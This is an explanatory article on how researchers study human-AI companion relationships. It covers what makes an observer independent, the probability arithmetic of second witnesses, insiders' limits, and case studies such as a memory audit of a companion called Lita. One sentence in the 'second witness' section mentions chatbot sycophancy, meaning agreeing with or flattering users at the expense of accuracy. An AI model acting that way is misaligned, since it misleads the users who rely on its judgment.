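# Independent observers in studies of human-AI relationships

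## What would make an observer of a human-AI relationship independent?

A human-AI relationship is repeated interaction, over weeks or longer, in which a person treats an AI system as a companion, partner, friend or colleague. Most current companions run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained AI system behind today's chatbots. Replika and Character.ai are two popular companion products, and some people form similar ties with general-purpose assistants. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction study these relationships, and some of them have AI companions of their own.

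Suppose a user reports, after eight months, that her AI companion understands her, or that it has changed through knowing her. She has read every message, and the companion can also be asked, but both are parties to the relationship, so neither is an independent observer. Her friends know about the relationship from her. The company that runs the product has the whole record, but it earns money from her subscription.

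An observer's independence depends partly on how companions work. An LLM generates each reply from the text the software gives it. A companion product adds to that text a description of the character, stored notes or old messages that serve as memory, and often custom instructions, which are the user's standing directions about how the system should behave. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a working companion by giving GPT-4.1 just four sentences of instruction (it was a companion, it should listen, it should keep its replies short) and, from the second session on, each participant's earlier chats. So when a user notices that her companion has changed through knowing her, one ordinary explanation is that the model is now given more text, much of which she wrote.

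Researchers mostly learn about these relationships from interviews and surveys. A smaller number of studies use autoethnography, in which investigators systematically record and analyse their own experience. All three methods rely on a participant's account. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *RealCompanion* that the interview and survey studies they review all use what people say about the interaction afterwards. Chat logs are the main alternative, but they are hard to get. Hwang and colleagues offered 303 companion users a $15 bonus for their chat histories, and 167 shared them. Behnam and colleagues released the logs of ten relationships, which contain 27,218 messages and span up to 120 days.

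### Three kinds of claim

"It understands me" can be a claim about what the AI does, about how the relationship has affected the person, or about what goes on inside the AI. Each claim needs different evidence, so an observer who can judge one may be unable to judge another.

Claims about behaviour are the easiest to check. If the user says that her companion brings up her sister's illness at the right moments, a checker can look in the log. If she says that it treats her differently from other people, the checker also needs the stored memory, the custom instructions and the version of the model, and has to compare the companion's replies with those from a fresh session, meaning a new conversation without the memory, instructions or history of the earlier one. If the fresh session gives much the same reply to the same message, eight months of acquaintance did not produce it. Behnam and colleagues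 found that only 3.4% of the messages in a random sample called for anything outside the current thread, so an apt reply is weak evidence of long acquaintance.

The same team made "understanding" checkable. For each of their ten people, they compiled a file on how the person thinks, feels and decides, and tied every entry to the messages behind it. Then they had three AI systems read the full history and write such a file from scratch. The systems recovered 86% to 89% of the entries, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote matched the file. The rest was traits and interpretations that the file did not support. Language models also drafted the reference files, which people then reviewed by hand, so those files may contain some of the errors they are meant to catch. Even so, an AI system's description can include most of what is true about a person while more than two-fifths of it is unsupported,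 and someone who recognises herself in the true part has no particular reason to notice the rest.

Claims about effects on the user, such as "I'm less lonely since I met him", depend on her testimony in a way that claims about behaviour do not, because only she feels the loneliness. Hwang and colleagues accordingly asked users to rate statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me" or that they would become restless if someone took the companion away. But the user cannot observe how she would have felt without the companion. To estimate that, a researcher needs measurements from before the relationship began and comparable people who never started one. It also helps to have an informant who knows her personally and reports on her from outside the relationship, and who may have noticed, for example, that she stopped coming to dinner.

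Other claims are about states inside the AI, such as that it cares about the user, misses the user, or feels understood in return. These can't be verified from a chat log, because an LLM learns from an enormous quantity of human writing about feelings and can produce more of it whether or not it has any feelings. Evidence would have to come from the system's internal workings, together with a theory of which workings amount to caring, and researchers have not agreed on such a theory. Outsiders have no great advantage in judging these claims, since sceptics who are certain that the AI has no inner states also lack one.

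Surveys can measure what people attribute to the AI. Hwang and colleagues had participants rate whether their companion "has experience and is aware of things", and then had 110 of them chat once a week with the plain research bot. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the bot, and by the third week their views of the bot had begun to converge on their views of the companion. So a good part of the rating seems to come from the person, even when they have chatted with the bot only three times. But the bot did carry over its earlier chats, so some of the convergence may have occurred because it had become more like a companion. The design doesn't separate these two explanations.

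### Four kinds of independence

An observer has independence of stake if they gain nothing from either answer. The familiar stake is money. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between rival experts, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Perhaps companies pick better drugs to study, but a reader who knew only the sponsor would still be right to give a company's favourable result less weight. With AI companions, the stake is often pride or grief. A user who has told her family about her AI partner has something to lose if he turns out to be a generic product. A researcher who built a career on warning against such products also has a stake in the answer.

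Independence of involvement means not being a party to the relationship. An engineer at the company has this independence with respect to a stranger's companion but plainly lacks independence of stake. The ethics approval for RealCompanion is a mild real example. The committee that approved the study and the release belonged to the operator that held the data, and Behnam and colleagues state that it was not independent of the operator. Its members were presumably not parties to the ten relationships, but their employer had an interest in the outcome.

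A therapist who has no AI companion and no stake in a client's relationship with one still lacks independence of information if she knows only what the client tells her each week. Both she and the client are embedded observers, meaning observers who take part in the relationship or whose view of it comes from a participant. Logs reduce this dependence but don't always remove it, since the user may choose which conversations to hand over.

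The fourth kind is independence of error, which defines the term. An independent observer is one whose errors about the relationship do not share a source with the participants' errors. The other three kinds matter mainly because they tend to produce this one, though they don't guarantee it. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the strut. Each method is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges one chicken female and the millions judge it male. None of the millions copied from a neighbour, and all of them looked at the bird themselves. Yet if everyone applies their method correctly, a bystander should give the two answers equal odds, because the millions share one method and so are all wrong in the same cases.

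Suppose two strangers read the user's complete log. Neither has a stake or has met her, and they don't confer. But both treat warm, specific replies as the mark of understanding, as she does, so they have the first three kinds of independence and lack the fourth. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, draws a related distinction between experts who decide autonomously and experts who have different perspectives. The two strangers decide autonomously but share a perspective. Wright argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely, because both allow a greater variety of criticism.

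Conversely, an observer can have some independence of error without any independence of stake or involvement. Suppose a user asks a friend to mix her companion's replies with replies from a fresh session and remove the labels, and then tries to pick out her companion's. She is a party to the relationship and badly wants to succeed, but wanting to doesn't help her pick correctly. The test therefore rules out the error one would most expect from her, at least for the narrow claim that she can tell the replies apart.

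### Judging the other judge

When a user and an observer disagree, each has to decide how much weight to give the other's opinion. David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), defends a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, a person deciding whether to revise their view in light of someone else's opinion should judge how reliable that opinion is without using the reasoning that led to their own view.

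The principle is meant to stop people from dismissing a disagreement by reasoning that they are right, so the other person must be wrong. Anyone could dismiss any number of experts that way. In Christensen's standard case, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend may discount the second's answer because she has had more wine or is tired, but not on the grounds that the answer is $43. If he has no independent reason to discount her answer, he should regard the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

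Both sides of a dispute about a companion can break this rule. The user breaks it if she reasons that the companion does understand her, so her brother must be closed-minded to doubt it. Her brother breaks it if he reasons that no chatbot understands anyone, so her report of being understood only proves she has been fooled. Each may use only evidence about the other that doesn't presuppose the answer, such as the fact that he has read three screenshots, that she hasn't slept properly since August, or that one of them has been wrong about this sort of thing before.

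Christensen notes that a person who gets $43 should become more confident if a reliable friend gets the same answer, but cannot gain that confidence by noticing their own answer. He also imagines a trial of a drug that ruins algebraic reasoning but leaves subjects feeling perfectly lucid. On tape, they insist, even heatedly, on answers that are plainly wrong. Someone who may have taken the drug can't find out whether they did by checking how clear-headed they feel. Likewise, a user's sincerity and sense of certainty can't show whether the relationship has affected her judgment of it.

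Lord (2013) argues in *From Independence to Conciliationism* that the Independence principle is false, and his counterexample suits insiders well. You move into a flat at 10 Maple Street, where post keeps arriving for Adams, the previous tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, infers from the letters that Adams still lives there. You know about the letters, but you also live in the flat. Surely you may dismiss Priscilla's view because you know who lives in your own home, yet Independence tells you to set that reasoning aside. Lord anticipates the reply that you can comply by citing only the fact that you have more evidence than she does. He finds it bizarre that you could mention having the evidence but not the evidence itself.

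A user might likewise tell a researcher who has read a sample of her logs that she has evidence the researcher lacks. About much of what she knows, she is right. She knows what she meant by a joke in March and whether the advice about her father worked, and an observer would be wrong to ignore this for the sake of independence. But the Maple Street case is clear because nobody doubts that a tenant can see who is in her flat, while the dispute in the companion case is often about whether the user can perceive what she claims to. If her extra evidence is a strong sense of being understood, and the question is whether that sense is accurate, then citing it assumes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related reply by the philosopher Richard Feldman to people who appeal to private evidence, which is that the other party has private evidence too, and yours isn't better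 just because it's yours. So the objection shows that Independence is too broad as a rule for people with unequal evidence, but the rule still applies when the doubt is about how someone reads their evidence.

### What a second witness adds

The value of independence can be calculated. Suppose an outsider initially gives a 10% probability to the claim that the companion treats this user in a way it would treat nobody else. A witness says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of that yes, which is how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the outsider's initial odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

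Now a second witness also says yes. What that adds depends on how likely the second yes was, given the first.

| Second witness | Chance of a second yes if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, equally reliable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64% |
| Only copies the first | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40% |

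The independent witness's yes multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9. The copier would have said yes whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 9. For the half-copier, the chance of a yes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 6 to 9.

Goldman proves in general that a second opinion adds evidence to a first only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Even someone who agrees only 80% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A chatbot inclined to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, may come close to being one. Two people can also fail this test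 without communicating. If they check the same log for the same sign of understanding and make no mistakes in applying it, the second will agree with the first whether or not the claim is true. The same worry arises about two AI models that learned from similar text.

Some writers dispute that dependent opinions are worthless. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whom Barnett sets out to answer, points out that a student who copies a neighbour's exam answer after considering whether the neighbour is any good at logic has told us something about the neighbour. That seems right, and it is compatible with the arithmetic, because a copier who vets the source is a little more likely to copy when the answer is true. Goldman also allows that a person can hear someone's reasons,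 look for holes in them, find none, and then agree for reasons partly their own. A friend who has only the user's account but has questioned her hard about it therefore provides better evidence than one who simply accepted it. On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if, having learned the second, you could have predicted the first with certainty. Researchers can check for this by considering, before they ask a second observer, whether they already know what that observer will say.

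A stake in the claim weakens the witness's own testimony, even when there is no second witness. If the user wants the claim to be true so much that she would say yes with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, her yes raises the outsider's probability for the claim only from 10% to 14%.

A half-copier's dissent is stronger evidence than their agreement. Suppose the first witness says yes and the half-copier says no. The probability of that no is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, a ratio of one quarter, which lowers the outsider's estimate from 31% back to 10%. A no from a fully independent witness would have the same effect. Someone who was copying would have said yes, so the half-copier's no can only have come from their own judgment. Likewise, a friend who usually goes along with the user adds little by agreeing with her, but the friend's objection counts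 as much as an independent witness's.

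## What can someone inside the relationship know, and what can they not?

A user who reports after eight months that her companion understands her has an advantage over any friend she might ask, because she was there for every conversation. But she also wrote much of what was said and influenced the companion's replies. She chose its name and character, asked the questions, complained about replies she disliked and continued the conversations she enjoyed. She can't easily tell which parts of what she observes are her own doing.

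### How participants shape what they observe

A companion can take its personality directly from its user. In early 2026 Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built an AI agent called Liv and added it to group chats with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) reports that he modelled Liv's personality on his own writing style and sense of humour. If he finds Liv's jokes funny, that is poor evidence that Liv has come to know him, because the jokes partly reflect his own humour.

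Users also shape replies through the questions they ask. Borges asked Liv how it felt to have its own phone number, which presupposes that Liv feels something. An LLM continues the text it is given, so it will tend to answer such a question as if the presupposition were true.

Even the people who write the prompts can misjudge their effect. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion they had built. Lita kept a file of notes about itself, and 99.5% of the 184 notes opened with one of two stock phrases. They at first took this for the underlying model's natural style, but withdrew the claim after rereading their prompt and finding that it offered both phrases as examples.

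Replies also depend on stored memory and on how a product presents it to the model. For RealCompanion, Behnam and colleagues gave models the same ten earlier messages under two different headings. Models referred to old messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often under the heading "retrieved memories" than under "earlier turns from this chat". The "retrieved memories" heading increased these references even in replies that didn't call for them. A companion may therefore bring up the past often because of a heading its developer wrote, which the user never sees.

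The user's memory is also selective. Suppose a companion refers to events from months ago forty times and is right half the time. If the user later remembers 80% of the hits but only 30% of the misses, she will recall sixteen right and six wrong, and put its accuracy at 73% instead of 50%. She will also leave out the times it should have brought something up and didn't, since she won't have noticed most of them.

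Researchers who study themselves have the same problem. *The interpreter as developer* (Zhao, 2026) is a study by a conference interpreter of how he built and used an AI tool for his own booth. He usually remembered a failure first and then looked for it in the logs. He could use the logs to correct his memory of these failures, but he could not find forgotten ones this way. He also read through the development dialogues in one pass, which gave him some chance of finding failures he had forgotten.

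### The Lita audit

Ikeda and Ishikawa compared three things that researchers rarely have together: what a companion says about itself, what its users believe about it, and what its software did. The users were nine IT consultants at the same company who routinely work with LLMs. They had access to the companion, Lita, on Slack for about 32 days from 9 March 2026. Lita had the persona of a child in the upper years of primary school, wrote a sentence or two at a time, and often started conversations itself. Afterwards, all nine users filled in an anonymous 70-item questionnaire.

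Lita's lasting memory had three layers. Long-term memory held facts about each user, the user model held observations about how each user tended to behave, and the self-narrative held first-person notes on what Lita had "noticed" about itself. In the user model and the self-narrative, Ikeda and Ishikawa intended repetition to raise an entry's confidence score. Each entry started at 0.3, and when a new entry matched an old one, the software should have raised the old entry's score by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. The software would delete the lowest-confidence entries when the store filled up and use the highest-confidence ones in later replies.

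None of this happened. The code split each entry at the spaces and counted two entries as a match if they shared at least three words. Japanese text doesn't normally have spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as one long word. Ikeda and Ishikawa checked all 1,225 pairs in the final self-narrative store and found that no pair shared a word. Every entry in both layers stayed at 0.3 for the whole deployment. Since no entry ranked above any other, the software discarded the oldest ones.

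The software wrote 402 observations about users and discarded 73.6% of them, keeping 106. Some loss was inevitable because the store held only twelve observations per person, but the software had no way to determine which twelve to keep. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the heaviest user and 10 of 15 about the lightest. Long-term memory worked as intended. It kept all 253 facts, and the software retrieved 39 of them more than once.

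The table compares what users thought with these records. The percentages are average ratings, where 0% is the bottom of the scale and 100% is the top.

| Claim about Lita | What users said | What the records show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages it started, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| It remembered past talks | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept | Supported |
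| It understood my interests | 50.0% | 73.6% of observations discarded, confidence never rose | Intended mechanism contradicted; understanding by another route unresolved |
| It changed through conversations with everyone | 1 of 9 agreed | Notes about itself never merged or gained confidence | Intended mechanism contradicted; change by another route unresolved |
| It understood me | 24.1% | No direct record; the user model comes closest | Unresolved |
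| It finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |

Ikeda and Ishikawa found that Lita did not build up a picture of its users in the way they had designed it to. But the surviving observations still went into Lita's prompts, so it may have understood some of a user's interests, and a midpoint rating for understanding may be about right. The audit therefore shows that none of the nine users could have known that the software was discarding observations, not that they were fooled. A user notices when Lita brings up last week's dentist appointment, but she sees no sign when the software discards an observation about her. Users could ask for a list of what Lita currently stored about them, but the list didn't show what had been discarded.

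The users were skeptical about the relationship itself. They read a short self-portrait written in Lita's voice and then rated seven statements drawn from it. They agreed with the four statements about Lita's own tastes, such as its sensitivity to sound, 72% of the time, but with the three about its relations with others only 22% of the time. Only one person agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations, and four picked that statement as the least representative. Six of the nine described Lita as "someone I don't really know yet". When asked for a single word, one user answered *fuyūrei*, a drifting ghost.

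Ikeda and Ishikawa explain the pattern by where the evidence is. Users can check a claim when the evidence is in the companion's behaviour or in themselves. When the evidence is in the companion's machinery, users see only individual successes and failures, and they also credit the successes to processes that never ran. Ikeda and Ishikawa say that they argued for this explanation but did not measure it, and they name two other explanations that their study design cannot rule out.

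One possible explanation for the doubts is that participants spent little time with the companion. For seven of the nine, a typical session lasted under five minutes, and people who hardly know a companion have little reason to agree that it has changed because of them. The other is that people may want a deeper relationship before they endorse any statement that sounds intimate. "Understood my interests" and "understood me" draw on the same stored information, but the more intimate wording scored less than half as high. Limited contact explains the doubts at least as well as the authors' own account does, though it explains less well why the memory ratings reached the midpoint. Either way, the scepticism of nine consultants after a month of short chats is weak evidence about someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year.

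The numbers are also uncertain. With nine respondents, the plausible range for the recall rating is 50.0% to 81.5%, so it may have been no higher than the midpoint. Several of the scales had poor internal consistency. The anonymous questionnaire couldn't be matched to the logs, so nobody can say whether the people whose observations Lita lost were the ones who felt least understood. Ikeda and Ishikawa also tried to estimate how many notes a repaired version would have merged, but the estimate depended heavily on what an AI judge counted as redundant.

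Lita didn't write the self-portrait. On 9 April Ikeda gave a copy of her notes to another AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted the portrait and the seven statements from recurring themes in the notes. He revised the draft and checked it against a fresh copy of the notes three days later. Four months after that, the audit revealed that the mechanism behind the notes had never worked. The statement about changing and growing condensed 33 notes, each recording one small change, into a single sweeping claim. So the users were partly rejecting Claude's summary and Ikeda's editing.

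Ikeda, an insider, had built the system and could read the whole store. He read it twice to check whether the portrait matched the notes. It did, but that check could not reveal whether the notes had ever accumulated into anything. According to Ikeda and Ishikawa, the fault was visible in just thirty lines of the write logs.

The builders' report of this fault is more credible than a report that Lita's memory worked well would be, because builders have little reason to invent faults in their own product. But the fault also made their paper more interesting, so they had something to gain from reporting it.

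### What transcripts add to self-report

People used Lita for a month, mostly in short sessions. The ten relationships in RealCompanion lasted between 36 and 120 days, and the longest transcript has 12,627 messages. Interviews and surveys have to rely on participants' memory, but Behnam and colleagues had every message, so they could count things that a participant could not reliably recall.

Users rarely wrote anything that depended on the more distant past, but when they did, the furthest message needed to understand it was a median of 2,157 messages back. Few people could say from memory what they wrote two thousand messages ago, or how often their companion has missed a reference to it.

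Transcripts also help separate real references to the past from apparent ones. A language model flagged 806 user messages as referring to something distant. A further step searched the history for records supporting each proposed reference and confirmed 422, but found no support for the rest, nearly half. A user who relies on her impressions makes similar guesses but usually has no occasion to check them against the history.

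Behnam and colleagues tested when AI models bring up the past, which bears on a user's belief that "it remembers me". They used messages that needed nothing from the past and varied what the models could see. The models never mentioned the past when no earlier messages were available, but did so 60.8% of the time when given ten earlier messages regardless of relevance. A user who treats every such mention as a sign of being known is therefore relying on something the models also do when the message doesn't call for it.

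Users also can't conclude that a companion remembered just because they see its replies get better. When the team replaced the last three messages with the ones they had recorded as relevant, replies to a random sample of messages improved by 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 2. Messages that needed no memory accounted for 96% of that gain. When the ideal reply did depend on the past, the same change improved replies by 0.455, so memory matters a good deal on the few occasions that call for it.

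Three AI systems also read each history in the dataset and described its author. Their descriptions overlapped with each other at 0.86 to 0.88, where 1 is complete overlap, but with the reference descriptions at only about 0.7. If a user asked all three what she was like, they would therefore agree with each other more than the evidence warranted.

RealCompanion also has limitations. A language model reworded every message to protect the ten people, so the transcripts lose their original wording and preserve their meaning only as far as the rewording succeeded. Two relationships account for 73% of the messages. Three of the ten people contributed no test messages that depended on the more distant past, so the findings about memory come from the other seven. All ten used the same product and agreed to publication, which many companion users would presumably refuse.

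RealCompanion covers long relationships, but its released files all derive from the conversations. The largest gap for this question is the lack of a separate record of whether users felt understood. Lita's audit has user ratings and system logs, but only for relationships that had barely begun. Testing whether long-term users are right about their companions would require ratings and logs from the same long-term users.

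### When the researcher is also the participant

Borges and Gill were more involved in the relationship they studied than either of those teams. Borges built Liv, talked to it daily, analysed his own reactions to it and set up Liv4All, a subscription product based on the same design. Their main claim is that six features lead people to stop treating an AI system as a tool and start treating it as someone: a name, a face, an entry in the phone's contacts, a personality modelled on a particular person, a place in group chats, and lasting memory. They argue that the power of the underlying model matters little.

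The evidence is about 16,000 messages from seven chats, one between Borges and Liv and six with groups of friends. The chats go back to December 2025, so some of the messages are from before Liv went live on 8 February. Twelve group members also filled in online forms, which the paper calls structured interviews, when it suited them. Borges did all the coding himself.

One of his friends was hurt that Liv hadn't responded to a photo of her baby. Another wrote to Liv after an outage, "just checking you're okay". Borges and Gill rightly give these messages more weight than the forms, because the messages were written at the time and people completed the forms after weeks or months of contact. Three of the twelve respondents also went on to build agents of their own. It seems clear that Liv's presence affected some of the group.

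Why it did so is much less certain. Borges had used ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants for years without feeling attached to any of them, and Liv runs on Claude, so he concludes that the six features made the difference. But Liv could also book a restaurant table by phone, buy a web domain, and remind him before a bill was due. The ordinary Claude session he compared it with could do none of this. Borges and Gill say these are not differences in capability, but they do affect what the system can do for its user, and people may well warm to an assistant that gets things done, whatever its name is. Borges also introduced the six features within weeks of each other, so the study can't show which of them mattered, as Borges and Gill acknowledge.

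His coding adds to the problem because he drew his categories from his own chats and then applied them to his friends' answers. One category, "threshold awareness", assumes that there is a threshold to be aware of. When one friend said that Liv was "still a bot" but also "one of us", the simpler reading was that the friend's view lay somewhere between the two. Borges and Gill prefer the reading that the friend held both views at once, believing on reflection that Liv was a tool but habitually treating it as someone. They acknowledge that their data fit both readings. A coder who had never met Liv might have started from the simpler reading.

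The friends aren't independent witnesses either. They met Liv through Borges, who told one group that it had organised lunches "completely independently", although it had used his credit card and email account. Friends learned from the invitation to take part that the research was about parasocial dynamics, meaning one-sided attachment of the kind viewers form to television presenters. People who disliked having an AI in the chat could leave the chat or ignore the form, and Borges and Gill expect that this inflated their results. Outsiders can't recode the messages because Borges keeps them private to protect his friends.

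One person can also do all the research in a study that looks more like an experiment. In an eight-person pilot posted on a discussion forum, participants were randomly assigned either to bring Claude a task or to talk to it with open curiosity and no agenda. The author expected the second approach, which they called relational presence, to bring out more authentic replies. The pilot looked at single conversations of at least fifteen exchanges, not relationships. The author devised the hypothesis, wrote the instructions, recruited the participants, chose the signs of authenticity from earlier observations, and then coded the transcripts alone.

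In the pilot, people told to chat without an agenda kept slipping back into tasks. The simplest interpretation is that the instructions didn't work, so the pilot never tested the hypothesis. The author instead took the slippage as evidence that instructions can't produce relational presence. That may be true, but if success would have supported the hypothesis and failure is taken as an insight into relational presence, the pilot could hardly have counted against the idea. A second person at any stage might have pointed this out. The author did keep the hypothesis from participants, call the results exploratory and ask for independent replication.

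Zhao developed, used and studied a tool that displays live transcription and translation while he interprets. Because it is a work tool, he had less emotional stake in the outcome than someone studying an AI partner would. He also took more precautions. The three he named were checking his account against timestamped logs, keeping the episodes that went badly, and stating the limits of each claim. The logs include 101 exchanges with the AI system that planned the software and 122 instructions to the one that wrote it.

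His most useful check was to replay the broadcast of a three-hour physics interview he had interpreted with the tool. He sampled 118 utterances and recorded whether the tool had caught each technical term. It caught 57% of the 194 terms. It did well on core physics vocabulary and on telling "proton" from "photon" (11 of 13 correct), but badly on rare names and longer terms.

Zhao writes that the tool's largest subjective benefit was as a safety net, because he could stop worrying about missed terms if he assumed they would appear on screen within seconds. In the replay, however, the tool failed to capture more than four in ten of the sampled terms. The comparison is imperfect, since the replay can't reproduce exactly what was on his screen that day, and the terms he missed may have been mostly ones the tool catches. He also scored the replay himself. Still, his report of feeling safer and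 his count of captured terms are both informative, and he needed the count to see how far his sense of safety exceeded the protection the tool gave him.

Zhao's countermeasures work best on claims about what the tool did. They can't show whether he interpreted better with it than he would have without it, and he doesn't claim they can. Borges also had timestamped messages and reported awkward cases, but he had nothing like the replay, a count that could have contradicted his own main claim.

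### The defence of insider knowledge

Defenders of insiders' accounts argue that some facts about a relationship can be known only from inside it, and that outsiders who ignore this make errors of their own.

The simplest version of the argument is that insiders have access to things outside observers don't. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project to build a chatbot for staff. The chatbot couldn't handle a spending log that would grow to more than 35,000 rows a year, so one of the researchers wrote a program to summarise the data first. The harder work was political. Colleagues feared for their jobs, and a manager publicly questioned the researcher's job title. Someone who studied the finished chatbot would have found none of this. Lee and colleagues argue that such work is hard to capture through outside observation alone,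 and their own case supports this.

It also shows the limits of what an insider can know. The researcher took the manager's helpful-sounding suggestions as an attempt to bury the project in bureaucracy. The paper calls this a perception but doesn't include the manager's side. An insider knows what it was like to receive the suggestions but has to guess why the manager made them. Similarly, a user who is certain what her AI companion meant is still guessing.

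Only Borges could have supplied many of the details of Liv's history. He named it on impulse when the setup program asked for a name, partly because he had always had a crush on the actress Liv Tyler. He bought it a phone number so it could speak in the group under its own name, and gave it a face because a blank circle looked awkward among his friends' photos. None of this was part of a plan to create a companion, but an outsider who saw only the finished product might reasonably have assumed that he had designed Liv to be loved.

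An outside observer can easily misread what people mean. A coder might take a friend's "just checking you're okay" as evidence that the friend believed Liv could be hurt. When asked later, the friend said that they would never check on an app that had crashed, and that an agent built just for you creates a different kind of attachment. Another friend objected when Borges started explaining how Liv worked, told him he was "ruining the magic" and insisted that Liv was one of them. The complaint about the magic suggests that this friend probably knew there was a trick, so the claim about Liv may have been closer to a decision to play along. An observer who read only that claim could take it for a mistaken belief about software.

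Two philosophers of science make the more general argument. Donna Haraway, in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), rejected the ideal of an observer who sees everything from nowhere. She argued that all observers have a body, a history and a position, and that those who leave theirs out are hiding it. She thought researchers become more objective by saying where they stand and taking responsibility for what they can see from there. On this view, a psychologist reading chat logs also has a position. The psychologist may never have had an AI companion, may work in a field that looks for disorders, and may have colleagues who would find such a companion embarrassing.

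Sandra Harding made a related argument for what she called strong objectivity, in works such as *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992). The usual methods of science are good at catching biases that differ between researchers, because their results will conflict, but bad at catching assumptions that nearly everyone in a field shares. Harding proposed that researchers start their questions from the lives of people the field has marginalized, and examine their own assumptions as critically as their subjects.

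Two judges have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases and in the same direction. Researchers may have correlated errors if they all assume that attachment to a chatbot is a symptom of loneliness. A contented companion user with a full social life may be the first to question that assumption. In that respect, an insider can be a more independent observer than the researchers, because her errors have different sources from theirs.

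Neither philosopher concluded that insiders are therefore right. Haraway warned against romanticising the view from below, and Harding wanted research to begin from marginal lives without treating everything said there as true. It also matters who is at the margin. In Liv's group chats, Borges had the most power because he controlled the agent and its memory. The baby's mother had less. She had agreed to have Liv in the chat, but nobody had explained that her photo would pass through software Borges ran and might be kept in a memory store that only he could search.

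Her situation, unlike his feelings about Liv, raises the question of whether agreeing to an AI's presence means agreeing to have it process what you post. Borges and Gill make this distinction their main practical conclusion. They also found the same flaw in their own research, which is how self-examination's defenders say it should work. Their friends had agreed to fill in a form, but not to let anyone analyse their messages, so the researchers went back to all thirteen people concerned and asked again.

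Autoethnographers have tried to build such discipline into their method. Lee and colleagues follow the sociologist Leon Anderson's five requirements for what he calls analytic autoethnography. The researcher must be a full member of the setting, examine their own part in events, appear openly in the text, talk to informants other than themselves, and aim for a theory that applies beyond the case. Talking to other informants adds the most independence, but only if they can tell the researcher something unexpected. Friends who learned about Liv from Borges and answered his questions on a form had limited opportunity to do so.

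The case for autoethnography is strongest when it is used to generate hypotheses, because the bias of the person who thought of an idea doesn't matter as long as someone else can test it. Borges and Gill say their theory's central distinction would fail if people spoke of an AI as someone just as often when it had no phone number and no place in a group chat. They also suspect that Borges felt the effect more strongly because he had built Liv, and they propose comparing him with Liv4All customers who only fill in a template. Someone unfamiliar with Liv might not have thought of that comparison. But insiders still influence the result by choosing which ideas get tested. Borges's list, for example, doesn't include the hypothesis that people became attached to Liv because it was useful.

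An insider's word should count most on how the relationship affects them, at least on what it feels like and what it means to them. Borges says he would miss Liv less than a human friend but more than any other technology he uses, and nobody is better placed to report that. He is less well placed to say what caused the feeling, or how he would be doing without Liv.

For claims about behaviour, insiders are good at knowing where to look and what a message was responding to, but the records should settle what happened. Borges believes his group chats have become livelier since Liv joined, though he allows that the novelty may wear off. His exported messages start two months before Liv joined, so he could check by comparing message counts from before and after. When behaviour depends on parts of the system the user can't see, as with Lita's memory, the user's impression can't replace the logs.

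The defence does not support claims about what goes on inside the AI. Someone who lives with a companion sees a great many of its replies, but having more of them doesn't make them better evidence of feeling. Liv once told a group chat that Borges was developing a relationship with it and that it technically had no feelings in return, then added: "Or do I? Kidding. I don't. Probably". Borges had talked to Liv more than anyone else had, but he could tell no better than a stranger which of those sentences was true.

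## Why is an outside observer hard to obtain?

Outsiders can see a human-AI relationship only through the user, the company that runs the AI, or both. Users decide whether to join a study, which conversations to share and when to drop out. The company decides what users can export and when the model changes. Outsiders may also misread good evidence because of what they already believe about people who love chatbots.

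### Private conversations and chosen excerpts

People tell AI companions things they may tell nobody else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories that users had donated. In the most revealing ones, some users described a persistent anxiety about death, or mental health problems linked to childhood trauma. Logs can also expose people who never agreed to take part, such as a sister whose illness worries the user. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for all kinds of donated personal data.

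Researchers therefore often let participants choose what to share. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. They then offered each participant an online board with 13 prompts about moments in the relationship, such as a bedtime conversation. Participants had a week to go back through their chats and post screenshots they were willing to share. Thirteen did so, and one offered a complete history.

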